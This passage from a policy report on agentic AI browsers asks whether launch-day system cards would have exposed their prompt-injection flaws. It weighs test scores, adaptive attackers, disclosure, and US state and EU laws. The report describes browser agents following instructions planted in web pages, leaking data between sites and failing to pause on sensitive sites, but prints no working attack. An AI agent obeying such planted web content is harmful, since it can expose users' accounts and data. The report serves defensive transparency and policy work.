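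The outcome also rewarded companies for not cooperating. Opera accepted Brave's report on Neon, fixed the flaw within hours and was named in the headline, while the companies that declined to work with Trail of Bits stayed anonymous. Brave avoided this with Comet by setting a publication date, giving Perplexity a week's notice and then naming the product. Perplexity had not fully fixed the flaw when Brave published, so some users were put at risk, but they also learned which browser to be careful with.

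## Would a system card have helped?

Customers learned about flaws in Comet and Neon from a rival browser maker, and about leaks between sites in Atlas from academics. They could have learned some of this earlier from system cards published on release day. The case for requiring a card rests on three claims: developers have safety evidence that outsiders lack, publishing it would change people's decisions, and the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. The first claim is well supported. The other two depend heavily on what the card contains.

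### Evidence that only the developer has

The browser maker is best placed to see how an agent's model, tools, memory and permissions work together. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that Perplexity, for example, has direct access to the environment where Comet's agent works. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who read only documents about the model may be falsely reassured.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap. The researchers from Duke, Stanford and UC Berkeley measured how often Atlas and Comet leaked data between sites, a figure neither maker had published. But their paper came out in June 2026, eight months after Atlas launched and two months before it closed. OpenAI could have run a similar test before launch and automated what the researchers did by hand.

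A more awkward objection is that some developers may have nothing to publish. The University of Cambridge's press release lists 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy, only four of which had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. If the other developers ran no such tests, a duty to publish would at first produce only statements that no tests were run. Those would still be better than silence, because they would confirm that no evaluation exists, while the Index's "None found" leaves that open. Having to make such a statement might also embarrass a company into running some tests, though nobody seems to have measured that effect for browsers.

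Staufer argued in the same press release that without proper disclosures, flaws may come to light only when someone exploits them. This is only partly right, because a company can test for flaws without publishing, as Perplexity did before it released Comet. Publication helps mainly by letting other people notice what the company did not test.

### Who would read it

Few people read a technical report before installing a browser, and a system card could make users worse off if it left them to judge the risks from a list of percentages. Willison called it "an unfair burden" to leave security decisions to almost any user.

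But a card can help people who never open it. Journalists, security researchers and company IT departments read such documents and pass on what they find, and an IT department may decide for thousands of employees. Willison himself is an example. The day after Atlas launched, he tested its Watch Mode on GitHub and an online banking site. Both times, the agent carried on instead of pausing when he switched to another application.

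Two attempts by one blogger are weak evidence, and OpenAI may have changed the feature later. But OpenAI had described the safeguard without publishing which sites it covered or how reliably it worked. If it had published both, Willison could have told his readers whether he had found a fault or had visited sites the safeguard didn't cover.

A system card also lets the public hold a company to its published claims. OpenAI's security chief wrote that users should eventually be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison replied that he would lend a trusted friend his logged-in browser only because a friend who abused that trust would face social consequences. An AI faces no such consequences, but a company would face questions if its agent failed much more often than the rate it had published.

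There is little evidence that system cards change users' decisions. Nobody knows how many of Comet's first customers would have signed out of Gmail if Perplexity had told them about the audit. The effect on reviewers and researchers is clearer, because they have repeatedly quoted the rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published.

### Good scores and old scores

Willison argued that 99 per cent is a failing grade in security, which is a serious objection to any system card with a good score. He also worried that OpenAI's references to "defence in depth" (several overlapping safeguards) could create a false sense of security. An attacker can install the browser, try attacks in private until one works, then use it against everybody else. An average score over a fixed set of attacks does not limit what that attacker can achieve.

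In the BrowseSafe++ tests, attacks that rarely worked in their original form succeeded far more often once an automated attacker could keep revising them. A system card that reported only the lower success rate would have misled readers.

This is a good reason to publish both figures, along with the number of attempts the attacker had, but a weaker one to publish neither, because users may assume the agent is safe even without a score. Willison is probably right that no current score would justify giving an agent free access to a bank account. But he approved of logged-out mode, which keeps the user's accounts out of reach whether or not the agent recognises an attack. A card should describe such limits next to the scores.

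Scores also go out of date because browser makers often change models and features. Dating each result and repeating the tests solves most of this problem. But a company could avoid retesting by calling every change minor, so the card should state in advance which changes will lead to new tests.

Old results still have some value as a baseline. OpenAI published results for both Operator and ChatGPT agent, so readers could see that ChatGPT agent, the newer product, was slightly worse at resisting attempts to steal data. Readers couldn't have made that comparison if OpenAI had deleted the Operator results as obsolete.

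### Attackers and small companies

A detailed card could help criminals by showing them how an attack works or which browser is the easiest target. OpenAI avoided the first problem in the ChatGPT agent card by publishing success rates without the details of successful attacks. The second is harder to avoid, but criminals can already compare browsers by installing them, so a published ranking would probably save them only a little time.

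Staufer and colleagues considered a similar danger and concluded that the benefits of transparency outweighed it. Their judgement offers limited support here, because they compiled information that was already public, while a card would contain new results. If a flaw has no fix yet, a company can leave out the details until a patch is ready and meanwhile tell users which feature to switch off.

The burden on small companies is the best argument against a long system card. A test costs about as much for a browser with 10,000 users as for one with 10 million, and few small companies could afford to repeat all the testing in OpenAI's cards.

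A short card takes far less work. The Duke, Stanford and Berkeley team ran 150 tests on Atlas by hand. A company that controls its own browser can automate such tests, so even a small team should be able to run 300 after each major change. The duty could also depend on what the agent can do. A sidebar that only summarises pages might need little more than a list of what it can read, while an agent that sends email would need test results. Company size is a poor guide, because a small company's agent can do as much damage in one person's inbox as OpenAI's.

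### Well-documented products that researchers rated as riskier

At first sight, more safety documentation seems to go with more danger. Anthropic published failure rates for Claude for Chrome from its first pilot onwards, yet Roesner and Kohlbrenner singled out that extension for caution. They also put Chrome with Gemini in the riskier group, although Google had explained each of its defences. They put Brave in the safer group, although its posts on prompt injection contained no tests of its own agent.

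Comet does not fit that pattern, because it launched with little safety documentation and the researchers also rated it as riskier. Seven browsers are also too few to establish such a pattern. A likelier explanation is that large AI companies' agents were rated riskier because they were powerful, and were better documented because those companies already had the staff and the habit of publishing tests.

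A failure rate shows how often an attack gets past the model, while the Washington team's ratings mainly reflect what the agent could reach afterwards. Suppose one agent follows 1 per cent of planted instructions but can send email, and another follows 20 per cent but can only write a summary. The first may well be more dangerous, even if its maker has documented it perfectly.

A company can therefore write an honest system card for a risky product. The study does not show that documentation is useless. Testing that would require comparing people who use the same browser with and without a card. If anything, the study shows what a card should include. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to build test pages to work out whether each agent could read content from other sites, and for some browsers they could only infer the answer. The browsers' makers already knew the answer and could have told users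 in one sentence.

### What a short launch document could contain

Seven items would cover most of what users and researchers were missing. Companies had published something close to each item for at least one product, but none of the five browsers launched with all seven.

| Item | What the company would state | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The browser version, the model and the test date, and which changes will lead to new tests | Dia's security notices, which gave the affected versions |
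| Permissions | What the agent can read, change and send, and what it can never do | Anthropic's list of actions that Claude for Chrome cannot take |
| Test set | How many tasks and attacks, who wrote them, which safeguards were on, and whether the attacker could adapt | OpenAI's description of its Operator tests |
| Failure rates | How often attacks succeeded and how often the agent made harmful mistakes, with a margin of uncertainty | Anthropic's attack success rates, without the margin |
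| Confirmations | How often the agent asked for approval when it should have | OpenAI's 92 per cent for Operator |
| Outside testers | Who tested the product, when, what they found and what the company fixed | The Comet audit, seven months after launch |
| Known flaws | Which problems remain and how users can protect themselves | Opera's post about the flaw in Neon, after the fix |

Many of the published tests were small, so their margins of uncertainty are wide. OpenAI reported that Operator's model followed planted instructions in 23 per cent of tests, across 31 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 40 per cent. The 92 per cent figure for confirmations came from 607 tasks, so its range is narrower, from 90 to 94 per cent.

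A perfect score needs a margin of error as well. If an agent resists every attack in *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. That is about 10 per cent with 31 tests and 1 per cent with 300. These margins cover only chance, not the possibility that real attackers are better than the company's testers, so the card should also name who wrote the attacks.

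The most important entry for a hypothetical browser might read: "Version 2.1 was tested on 3 March while logged in to email and shopping sites. The agent followed planted instructions in 6 of 300 runs (2 per cent; plausible range 1 to 4 per cent). An attacker with 50 attempts per task succeeded on 40 per cent of tasks." Most buyers could understand that, and a reviewer could compare it with the entry for a rival browser.

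### American state laws and the companies they miss

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI developers to publish safety information. None was in force when Mariner, Comet, Dia, Neon and Atlas launched. California's SB 53 was the first to take effect, on 1 January 2026.

The laws apply to companies that train very large models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue, including that of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

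Running Neon on models from OpenAI and Google does not make Opera a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The same is true of Perplexity and The Browser Company when they use other companies' models. So none of the three laws covers the browser makers that have published the least test data.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, is a less certain case. The laws count the computing power used for both the original training and later changes, so Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or substantially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. Under the California and New York definitions, however, the developer itself must apparently have used that much computing power, or intend to. The laws would then not cover a browser maker that gave someone else's model a little extra training. New York's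 original act also covered models derived from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation", in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, but lawmakers removed that clause in March 2026.

The laws differ mainly in their dates, deadlines and audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first to require independent audits.

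| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

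Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly count as large frontier developers, but even they need not publish the figures that browser users lacked. When one of them releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card or model card with this information meets the requirement.

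A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes cyberattacks and theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that hijacked millions of browsers at once might qualify, but an agent sending one user's bank details to a criminal would not. The reporting duty also depends on the model being new, so a company could apparently build an already documented model into a new browser without writing another report.

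Illinois's audits will not fill that gap either, because the auditor will check whether a developer has complied with the law and its own safety framework, not how often its browser obeys instructions on a malicious page.

These laws let developers remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule would suit browser cards well, because a browser maker could withhold working attacks while still publishing the failure rate.

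The laws may change. New York's regulator can consider requiring developers to publish more, which might include tests of agents, but only for developers the law already covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. California's lawmakers wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that those companies' models might need further legislation later. Congress could also override the state laws, as the White House was urging it to do in March 2026, according to Cooley.

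### European rules on AI and on browser security

The European Union's AI Act does not require a public safety report for an ordinary agentic browser. Its most demanding rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and a general agent for shopping and email is probably not one of them. Those rules are also not yet in force. Amendments postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

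The act's transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). This rule may affect browsers that draft emails. It would be a change for much of the industry, since only three of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* supported watermarks on generated media. But marking an email does not show the sender how often the agent follows planted instructions.

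The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software, is more relevant because it applies to browser makers whether or not they trained the model. Its *Annex III Important Products with Digital Elements* (2024) lists "standalone and embedded browsers". An extension such as Claude for Chrome may be harder to classify.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

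- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident

These reports go to a national response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They help the authorities coordinate a response, but customers may never see them.

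The duty would also have missed most of the known flaws in agentic browsers. TechTarget explains that "actively exploited" means attackers have used the flaw in the real world, so a flaw that the company patches before then does not count. Brave and Trail of Bits found flaws through research, and nobody has shown that attackers used them.

Prompt injection may test the legal definition of "vulnerability". In October 2026, Perplexity's researchers reported tens of thousands of attacks from live websites, though this does not show that any succeeded against Comet. If one did, Perplexity would have to decide whether the model's tendency to follow instructions on a web page counts as a vulnerability. It could not wait for its own engineers to notice the attack, because a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*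 (2026).

The reporting duty is not retroactive, but it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. OpenAI closed Atlas a month before the duty began. If OpenAI had sold the browser in the EU and now learned that criminals were exploiting a flaw in copies still on people's computers, it would probably have to report the flaw.

The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). Browser makers will then have to meet security requirements for the product itself and for how they handle vulnerabilities. They will also need technical documentation, but this is mainly for regulators to inspect, and they need not publish it.
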